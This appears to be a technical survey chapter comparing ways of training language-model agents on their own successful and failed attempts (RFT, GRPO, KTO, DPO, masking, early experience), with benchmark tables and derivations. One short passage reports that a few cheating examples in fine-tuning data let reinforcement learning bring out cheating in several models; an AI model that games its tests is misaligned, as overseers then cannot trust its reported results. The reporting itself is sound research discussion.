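Slinko and colleagues' step rejection fine-tuning uses a critic model to mark the harmful steps in each failed trajectory, without needing continuations or pairs. The trainer then runs SFT on the trajectory, keeping those steps in the context but masking them from the loss, as *ReTerm* does with failed attempts.

Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed software-repair trajectories from an existing collection produced by a stronger model. Claude 4 Sonnet was the critic. They ran each model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

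| Training data | Bugs resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failures, unmasked | 28.5 |
| Failures, masked | 29.7 |
| Successes only (RFT) | 30.9 |
| Successes and failures, unmasked | 28.5 |
| Successes and masked failures | 32.2 |
| Successes and failures, both masked | 29.4 |

Models trained on failures alone scored within 2.4 points of models trained on successes, which supports the view that most steps in a failed attempt are worth imitating. Adding masked failures to the successes raised the score by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. This gain is only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points between two models trained with different random seeds. The masked method also used twice as many trajectories. The original collection contains nearly 10,000 successes, so the researchers could have tested whether adding 5,000 more successes helped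 just as much.

The critic cost $660 for 5,000 trajectories, about 13 cents each. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were harmless. These errors may be why masking the successes as well lowered the score. Another possibility is that some apparent detours in a successful attempt are useful, for example when the agent rules out a wrong explanation for a bug.

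These trajectories came from a stronger model, so even the unmasked text had a lot to teach. An agent training on its own attempts would learn less from such text, because a model that imitates all of its own output has no expected gradient at the start. If $m$ is 1 for a masked step and 0 otherwise, the expected direction of the first update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-m)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[m\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big]$$

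Leaving a step out of the loss would therefore have the same initial effect as lowering its probability. At first, the agent would learn only from the critic's marks, so the critic's errors would matter much more than they did in this experiment.

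## What failures add: unpaired losses and online reinforcement learning

The point about masking a bad step also applies to discarding a whole failed attempt. When an agent trains on its own attempts, methods that discard failures and methods that penalise them therefore start out more alike than their losses suggest.

### One scale for all the methods

Every method so far changes the model in a direction of the form

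$$\sum_i w_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(e_i \mid u)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attempt $e_i$. A positive weight makes the attempt more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. RFT gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore treats RAFT, an online form of RFT, as a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights each attempt by its reward.

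GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of attempts at one task and sets the weights by comparing them:

$$w_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so each success gets a weight of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets 0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the group has no effect on the model.

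The table gives the weights at the first update for the group with two successes. It includes two methods, KTO and Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, that learn from failures without pairing them with successes.

| Method | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1 | 0 |
| Penalising failures only | 0 | −1 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |
| KTO, equal class weights | β/2 | −β/2 |
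| DPO on all 12 pairs | 3β | −β |
| Negative-aware Fine-Tuning | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

In DPO, each pair starts with a weight of $\beta/2$, and each success belongs to six pairs and each failure to two. DPO on all pairs therefore weights a success three times as heavily as a failure in this group, as do Negative-aware Fine-Tuning and GRPO.

If the attempts come from the current policy, adding the same constant to every weight does not change the expected update, because a model that imitates all its own attempts stays the same on average. Only the gap between the weights for successes and failures matters. RFT gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0. Subtracting 1 from both gives 0 and −1, so penalising only failures has the same expected first step as imitating only successes. In the toy shopping task, both have a slope of 0.10.

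At this stage, also using the failures mainly reduces noise. In the toy task, a single attempt's contribution to RFT's estimate of the slope has a variance of 0.09. Subtracting the average reward, so that successes get 0.6 and failures −0.4, lowers the variance to 0.05. A hundred attempts then give as precise an estimate as 180 under RFT.

The methods differ more once the trainer takes several steps on the same batch. RFT stops changing the model when the model has learned to copy the kept attempts. A penalty has no such stopping point, since a failed attempt can always become less likely. GRPO therefore limits each step. For every token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises

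$$\min\big(\rho\, w,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, w\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the loss stops lowering a token's probability in a failed attempt once that probability has fallen by 20%. Fresh attempts then replace the batch.

### Learning from failures without pairs

DPO can use a failure only if the trainer also has a better attempt at the same task. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed this requirement in 2024 with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, write its loss as

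$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{e \in \mathcal{D}^+}\Big[\lambda_+ \log\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r_\theta(e) - z_0)}\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{e \in \mathcal{D}^-}\Big[\lambda_- \log\big(1 + e^{-(z_0 - \hat r_\theta(e))}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$ are the good and bad attempts, $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are their class weights, and $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implied reward, as in DPO. The loss pushes the reward of good attempts above the baseline $z_0$ and that of bad attempts below it. The original version uses the sigmoid instead of its logarithm, which also reduces the weight of examples that the model gets badly wrong.

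For a query with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, this loss is lowest when the implied reward is $\log(s/f)$ plus a constant shared by both queries. In the toy task, the good query has 30 successes and 20 failures, and the bad one has 10 and 40. The two implied rewards therefore differ by $\log 1.5 - \log 0.25 = \log 6$. With a suitable baseline, KTO reaches the same policy from 100 separate attempts as DPO from 2,400 pairs.

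Sinha and colleagues used KTO in a simulated New York, where 150 agents try to reach a destination and 100 others try to talk them into passing billboards. Over ten rounds, the share of the first group that arrived rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, though it fell several times along the way. The researchers trained both groups, and a larger model expanded the data before each round, so the experiment does not show how much the failures contributed.

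Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, which Huayu Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses failures to estimate the policy that RFT copies. Let $p$ be the success rate on a task, and let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the distributions of successful and failed attempts. The policy that made the attempts is a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_0 = p\,\pi_+ + (1-p)\,\pi_- \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_- = \frac{\pi_0 - p\,\pi_+}{1-p}$$

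The trainer replaces $\pi_+$ with the new policy $\pi_\theta$. Minimising the loss then raises the probability of the successes under $\pi_\theta$ and of the failures under $(\pi_0 - p\,\pi_\theta)/(1-p)$. The failure term makes failed attempts less likely under $\pi_\theta$. It levels off as their probability approaches zero, so pushing them down without limit gains little.

In the toy task, 75% of the successes and a third of the failures contain a good query, which gives the expected overall share of $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.333 = 0.5$. With unlimited data, a round of this method would therefore end at the same 75% as a round of RFT. With 100 attempts and a known success rate, adding the 60 failures to the 40 successes reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 6.8 percentage points to 5.5. The benefit grows as failures become rarer. For an agent that succeeds 90% of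 the time, the ten failures in a batch of 100 would usually give a more precise estimate than the 90 successes.

### Training on successes alone

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that failures contributed surprisingly little on mathematics. They trained two models on about 860,000 problems. In each iteration, the current model made four attempts at each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct attempts, and RAFT++ also limited each update, as GRPO does. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

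| Method | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Repeated DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO with the first model and within 0.8 with the second. DPO did worse than even the simpler RAFT, but Xiong and colleagues ran DPO with different code, which may explain some of the difference.

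RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. During those early iterations, the entropy of the model's output fell quickly, which means the attempts became more alike. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on how much more likely a token could become in one step, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved for longer. Training on failures may therefore have helped GRPO mainly by keeping its attempts varied.

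Training on some failures did harm. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, plain REINFORCE gives each a weight of −1, although none of them shows what would have worked. Removing such groups improved training considerably, while removing groups of four correct answers made little difference. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores groups without a correct answer. One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation, because subtracting the group average also gives those groups a weight of zero but did not improve training on its own.

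### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems, with eight new attempts per problem. They used only the successes, only the failures, or both, and then measured pass@k for up to 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
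|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising failures alone achieved nearly the full gain in single-attempt accuracy on MATH and preserved pass@256. Training on successes alone did almost as well on a single attempt but lost 5.7 points on pass@256. The AIME figures are much less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points.

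Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long reasoning phase. They trained it with that phase switched off. Training on successes alone did not improve the model, but training on failures alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the reasoning phase on. GRPO reached 93.9%.

A model can learn from a wrong answer because its token probabilities must add up to one. If it gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1, penalising the wrong token lowers its score in proportion to 0.5 and raises the others in proportion to 0.4 and 0.1, so the more likely alternative gains most. If the model is 99% sure of a token, the same penalty lowers that token's score by a fiftieth as much. Training on a failed solution therefore leaves its correct grammar largely intact, and should do the same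 for tool-call syntax that an agent has already mastered.

This does not explain why the two halves of the data produce such different models, since their expected first steps are the same. A likely reason is noise on problems that the model always solves. Training on successes keeps updating the model on these problems, and although the updates average zero, some correct solutions gain probability by chance at the expense of others. These changes add up until a few solutions dominate. Training on failures makes no updates on these problems. Consistent with this explanation, entropy fell sharply with training on successes alone and stayed close to the untrained model's with training on failures alone.

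Both studies found that training on successes alone quickly improves single attempts but makes them less varied. They differ over failures on problems that the model never solves. Training on these failures harmed Xiong and colleagues' Llama model, but Zhu and colleagues included them in their successful training on failures. The strength of the starting model may explain this difference. Zhu and colleagues' model already solved 63% of MATH problems, so its second choice was often right, while the Llama model averaged 13% on its tests and would often have replaced one wrong answer with another. Zhu and colleagues recommend weighting failures heavily when the starting model is strong.

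The kind of failure matters too. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. For an agent, a bug fix that fails one test out of fifty is probably a better negative example than a run that never opened the right file.

### A controlled comparison of RFT and GRPO

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) asked whether RFT could match GRPO if both had the same prompts and verifier. In each problem, the model starts with a range of whole numbers, filters and transforms them in several steps, and reports a single result such as their sum or median. Chaudhry used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 from the mixed set that the untrained model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. These 73 "curated"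 prompts are the most likely to give GRPO a group with both successes and failures.

For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 attempts per prompt from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and removed exact duplicates. Chaudhry chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data by searching over 27 training runs. GRPO used a published recipe without a search and made 300 updates, each based on eight new attempts at each of eight prompts. Both methods had 19,200 attempts on each of the easy and mixed sets. On the curated set, RFT had 14,016 and GRPO had 19,200. Chaudhry ran each combination with three random seeds.

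| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Each score is the percentage of 300 new problems that a model solved. The untrained model scored 67.3, so a single round of RFT hardly improved the model. Most of GRPO's gain over the untrained model came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these, the RFT models 23% to 30% and the GRPO models 41% to 58%.

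GRPO also made the answers longer, and more of them reached the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off RFT answer were right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, too many GRPO answers reached the limit for a fair comparison. GRPO needed correct rewards. With a random reward, it lowered the score to 47.7, and with a reward for correct formatting, it scored 63.7.

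Before training began, Chaudhry predicted that the curated prompts would let RFT recover most of GRPO's advantage, because GRPO in effect selects such prompts itself. RFT instead scored 2.7 points lower with them than with the full mixed set.

Repeating RFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30% of the gap. Three rounds on the curated prompts, each using attempts from the latest model, reached 70.1%. The 30% figure is uncertain because repeated RFT also took more training steps, and testing the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

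The experiment doesn't show which differences between the methods caused the remaining 7.7-point gap. GRPO learned from failures and compared attempts within groups, but it also sampled from an updated model 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and made more attempts. Chaudhry's RFT also had a known weakness. It didn't limit the number of successes per prompt, so hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but only 7% of the attempts kept for training. A limit might have narrowed the gap, since GRPO gained most on hard problems.

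These results need not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues. RAFT sampled from the current model in every iteration and used hundreds of thousands of problems, whereas Chaudhry's main version of RFT made several passes over one set of attempts at no more than 100 prompts. To isolate the effect of the failures, Chaudhry would have needed to run GRPO's schedule with the failures' weights set to zero. Xiong and colleagues did something close to this on mathematics, where ignoring failures lowered the score by less than a point.

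### Software agents

The evidence from agents is mixed and less controlled. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared RFT with two methods that learn from unpaired failures, KTO and OREO. OREO also learns to estimate the value of intermediate steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with RFT on 2,000 trajectories resolved 18.0% of the bugs. The models trained with KTO and OREO, on 1,800 trajectories each, resolved 17.2% and 17.0%.

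The gaps are four or five bugs out of 500, and RFT had slightly more data. In a second experiment, RFT on 2,300 successes reached 21.2% and beat every combination that used some of the successes for OREO instead. The two RFT results differ from each other by more than the methods do, so the ranking is uncertain.

The successful trajectories also came from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, so "RFT" here means imitating a teacher's successes. The failures came partly from DeepSeek-V3 and partly from the model in training. A model trained with KTO could therefore lower its loss by learning to tell the two models' styles apart, as can also happen when expert demonstrations are paired with an agent's own failures. Wang, Hou and their colleagues also suspect that mixing the two sources was a problem, and suggest that the model's own failures may have added noise.

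Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used only the agent's own attempts and got much larger gains from online training. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which often wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed, excluding from the loss any turn that caused a formatting error.

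They then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed and loosens the upper limit on each policy update. In every iteration, the current model made ten attempts at each of 100 to 300 tasks. The second stage doubled the number of turns allowed and removed tasks that the agent had never solved or now solved too often.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | Newer tasks, pass@1 |
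|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| After RFT | 20.5 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| After the first stage of DAPO | 35.7 | 54.6 | 31.2 |
| After the second stage | 39.0 | 58.4 | 31.7 |

The last column covers tasks from June 2025 that were outside the training set. RFT added 9.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and online training added another 18.5. Online training helped little on the newer tasks, and some of its gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from testing the final model with twice as much context.

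The online stages ran for more than 100 iterations, with up to 3,000 new attempts in each. The result shows that online training can improve an agent well beyond what one round of RFT achieves. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the failures, because no comparison ran further rounds of RFT with as many attempts.

Trainers often discard attempts that exceed the length limit because they consider the rewards unreliable. Golubev and colleagues observed that their agent had got stuck repeating the same actions in many of these attempts. Discarding them removed the penalty for looping, which could make loops more frequent as training went on. RFT also discards these attempts, so it can make looping rarer only by making other behaviour more likely.

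They also found that online training depends on sampling from exactly the policy that the loss assumes. Without their knowledge, a software upgrade began to filter out unlikely tokens during sampling. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten iterations, and recovered once they switched the filters off.

### Preference pairs against online updates

Programming tests allow a closer comparison between DPO and GRPO. *ReST-RL* compares a version of ReST-EM that replaces the SFT step with DPO on the model's own attempts against GRPO, DAPO and the paper's own method, which restarts GRPO from promising partial solutions. It does not include ordinary ReST-EM, so the results do not show how SFT would have done. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-8B after two rounds.

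| Training | APPS | Average of five other coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.673 |
| DPO | 0.153 | 0.695 |
| GRPO | 0.403 | 0.695 |
| DAPO | 0.428 | 0.695 |
| GRPO from partial solutions | 0.565 | 0.727 |

GRPO averaged 0.590 over all six tests and DPO 0.526, but the two did equally well on the tests other than APPS. With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, GRPO averaged 0.497 and DPO 0.492, compared with 0.493 for the untrained model. All the methods used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the rate Song and colleagues used for DPO on agents, so DPO may have changed the model too little to show what it can do.

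### The order of stages in published pipelines

Developers usually combine these methods, in an order that depends on what the starting model can already do. DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, first with SFT on a few thousand long worked solutions and then with GRPO on tasks with checkable answers. It then used RFT to transfer what this model had learned to a fresh copy of the original base model. It sampled solutions from the trained model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the copy on about 600,000 of them, together with 200,000 examples of writing, question answering and other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness.

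Golubev and colleagues ran RFT before online reinforcement learning because their model could not yet format its commands reliably. RFT also gave the online stage more to learn from, since a group of attempts that all fail has no effect in GRPO or DAPO. It raised the share of benchmark tasks with at least one success in ten attempts from 31.0% to 43.0%. A model that starts out stronger may not need this step. DeepSWE, another software agent from 2025, went straight to online reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B, and Golubev and colleagues report that it rose from 23.0% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

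Some later pipelines repeat the stages, as *EvoCUA* did with RFT and DPO. *ReST-RL* alternates between collecting attempts offline and running GRPO on the tasks and partial solutions it selects from those attempts.

An early imitation stage also affects what online training later reinforces. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, a few cheats among the fine-tuning examples were enough for reinforcement learning to bring out cheating in several models. Checking the kept attempts for cheats is therefore more important when online training will follow RFT than when training stops there.

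## When training on an agent's own attempts beats expert demonstrations

Saying that an agent improved by training on its own attempts can mean that it does better than it did before any training, that its attempts add something to the demonstrations it has already learned from, or that they help more than additional demonstrations of the same cost would have.

Many of the large gains reported so far show only that training on an agent's own attempts beats no training. RFT without demonstrations more than doubled the score of Song and colleagues' shopping agent, but training on demonstrations raised it further. Golubev and colleagues did not compare their software agent with one trained on demonstrations. Two results on mathematics favour a model's own attempts over more expert data. Singh and colleagues' models learned more from their own solutions than from human ones, and a round of RFT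 in Setlur and colleagues' experiments matched SFT on about twice as much teacher data. The evidence on agents is thinner, and one of the clearest tests favoured expert data.

### SWE-Gym

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built a training environment of 2,438 software tasks from 11 Python repositories. Each task comes with its dependencies installed and unit tests to verify solutions. Preparing the tasks took about 200 hours of human work. The main experiments used OpenHands, a scaffold that gives the model a terminal and a file editor and leaves the planning to the model.

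The researchers first collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering 294 tasks, and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on them. The table gives the percentage of bugs resolved. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 tasks from SWE-bench.

| Model size | Verified, before | Verified, after | Lite, before | Lite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.8 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
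| 14B | 4.0 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| 32B | 7.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 15.3 |

Scores were still rising with the number of trajectories when the data ran out, so more demonstrations would probably have helped.

Pan and colleagues then tried training on the agent's own attempts. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model attempted each task six times, and 868 attempts succeeded, or about 6%. The researchers fine-tuned the original model again on these successes and the 491 teacher trajectories together. Adding the agent's own successes to the demonstrations lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite from 15.3% to 8.7%, or from 46 tasks to 26.

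In theory, an agent that copied its own successes exactly would do at least as well on the training tasks as before, so the fall needs another explanation. Pan and colleagues suggest that a better training method, such as PPO, or a stronger base model might have helped. The mix of training data may also have contributed. Training restarted from the original model, and 64% of the trajectories in the set came from the student, the weaker of the two sources. Easy tasks may have crowded out hard ones. The student also had bad habits that the new model could learn, such as repeating the same action at least three times in a row, which it did in 18% of its attempts on SWE-bench Lite.

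The researchers had slightly more success with Moatless Tools, a scaffold that shortens the task by leading the model through fixed stages. They used no teacher here. In each of two rounds, the model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks, and the researchers kept at most two successes per task, preferring the shorter ones.

| Model size | Measure on SWE-bench Lite (%) | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 |
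|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Bugs resolved | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 7B | Attempts with no edit | 56.3 | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| 32B | Bugs resolved | 19.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 32B | Attempts with no edit | 24.3 | 18.3 | 9.7 |

Self-improvement raised the larger model's score from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks out of 300, and the smaller model solved nine more. The paper's summary says that self-improvement "boosts performance up to 19.7%", which is the larger model's final score rather than its gain. Both models learned to edit the code far more often, but the share of edited attempts that worked fell from 16% to 13% for the smaller model and from 25% to 22% for the larger. As with SFT on demonstrations, much of what the models learned was to submit an edit at all. The larger model already did that in most attempts, which may be why it had little to gain. Pan and colleagues blame the restricted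 set of actions and the training method.

The agent's own attempts were more useful for training a second model to predict whether a trajectory had succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained this model on successes and failures from both the teachers and the fine-tuned agent. When the agent made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and the second model picked one, the score rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 42.8%. When the second model was trained only on the teachers' trajectories, the score levelled off at about 22%. An agent's mistakes evidently help a model learn to recognise that agent's mistakes, but this method requires 16 attempts every time someone uses the agent.

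### Learning from consequences without a verifier

Zhang and colleagues' early-experience method uses the agent's own actions without rewarding them or checking whether they succeeded. At each point in an expert demonstration, the current model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and the environment runs each one for a single step. The trainer records the result, such as an error message or a new page.

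The method has two versions. The first trains the model to predict the environment's response. If $h$ is the history, $a'$ an alternative action and $o'$ the response to it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \pi_\theta(o' \mid h, a')$$

These are the tokens that ordinary SFT masks out. After this stage, the model trains on the demonstrations as usual.

In the second version, called self-reflection, the model sees the results of its own action and the expert's, then explains why the expert's action was better. For example, it might explain that the $30 red shirt it chose exceeds a $20 budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt does not. The model then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

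Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with three models in eight environments, using the same number of training steps as for plain imitation. Both beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, which is scored by word overlap with the right answer.

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | Predicting responses | Self-reflection |
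|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

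Prediction helped most on WebShop, where pages respond in regular ways, while self-reflection helped most on planning itineraries, where the agent has to satisfy many constraints at once. On ALFWorld tasks that differed from the training tasks, prediction raised the score from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar tasks.

The explanations have to be based on what the environment returned. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying alternatives, as in STaR, its WebShop score fell to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO with the expert's action as chosen and the model's alternative as rejected, but training collapsed within tens of steps. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 53.1%, better than imitation but worse than either version of early experience. Training had also collapsed when Song and colleagues used step-level pairs of expert and agent actions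 on WebShop.

These results are good evidence that training on an agent's own actions can add to demonstrations, and they come closer than SWE-Gym to testing whether it can replace further demonstrations. With an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, early experience beat imitation of the full set, and on ALFWorld half the demonstrations were enough. The comparison doesn't count the extra work of running the alternative actions, and there can be up to ten recorded responses for each expert step. That work is small in a simulator but harder to ignore on a live website, where the agent has to actually carry out each alternative.

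The method still depends on the expert, because every alternative branches off from a demonstration and every explanation ends in the expert's action. The agent also takes only one step of its own before the trainer returns to the expert's path, so it sees the immediate result of a mistake but doesn't practise recovering from one several steps later.

Online reinforcement learning can provide that practice. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with identical settings from the different starting models on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA. Models that began with early experience finished ahead of those that began with imitation. Their lead grew during training on ALFWorld, and on the other two benchmarks it sometimes shrank but never reversed. GRPO with no earlier training performed worst and was unstable.

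### New abilities or more reliable ones

An agent may succeed more often after training without being able to do anything it could not do before. Wu and colleagues had found that self-training mostly teaches a model to pick answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about online reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training, allowing up to hundreds or thousands of attempts at each mathematics, programming or visual problem. Each attempt was a single response.

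The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

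Average accuracy and average pass@128 can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 40%. Given 128 attempts, the model almost always solves the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second at least once falls from 92% to 12%. Average pass@128 therefore falls from 96% to 56%.

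Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were guessing. They read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one solution. The programming results showed the same pattern, and passing a full set of programming tests by luck is even harder. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them.

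By contrast, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, so learning from a stronger teacher had widened the range of problems it could solve. The comparison did not control for the amount of training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would catch up. Later studies report that prolonged reinforcement learning can also widen the range. Still, for problems solved in one response, the results from Yue and colleagues favour demonstrations when the aim is to teach something new.

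### What changes over many turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment might give different results, since it supplies experience the model could not produce alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this with GRPO on multi-turn programming, function calling, database queries and crossing a frozen lake in a grid world. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. However, the detailed figures are for eight attempts, which may be too few to show whether the base models would catch up, since those in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds.

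The trained agents did not make better decisions at every step. Zhu and colleagues took points from the middle of trajectories by both models and had each model propose 16 actions at each point. On the frozen lake they calculated the exact value of every action, and in programming they ran the unit tests on the code written at that step. The trained Qwen3-4B's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of states on the lake and 46.8% in programming.

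The researchers then inserted a wrong action just before the decision. The trained model now did better than the base model in 65.7% of states on the lake and 67.3% in programming. When both models continued from the same errors, the trained model finished 51.3% of the lake tasks and 38.5% of the programming tasks, while the base model finished 38.6% and 22.9%. The trained model's advantage also grew towards the end of a trajectory. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10.

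The measures may partly explain that fall. The calculation for the lake assumes perfect play after each action, but an agent that sometimes makes mistakes may be right to choose a safer route than a perfect player would. Testing the code at every step also gives a low score to turns spent diagnosing a problem.

An agent that learns to repair more of its errors can complete new tasks even if it makes as many errors as before. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent makes an error at 30% of them, and any unrepaired error ruins the attempt. Without repairs, the agent succeeds in $0.7^{20} \approx 0.08\%$ of attempts, so a hundred attempts have about an 8% chance of including a success. If it learns to repair two-thirds of its errors, it succeeds in $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of attempts, and a hundred attempts are almost certain to include a success. Yet the base model may have been capable of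 every action in the successful attempts. Over many steps, greater reliability can therefore look like a new ability, which may explain why the single-turn and multi-turn results differ.

Expert demonstrations seldom teach agents to recover from mistakes, but recovery takes extra turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit.

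| Task | Base, quarter | GRPO, quarter | BudgetMix, quarter | Base, full | GRPO, full | BudgetMix, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
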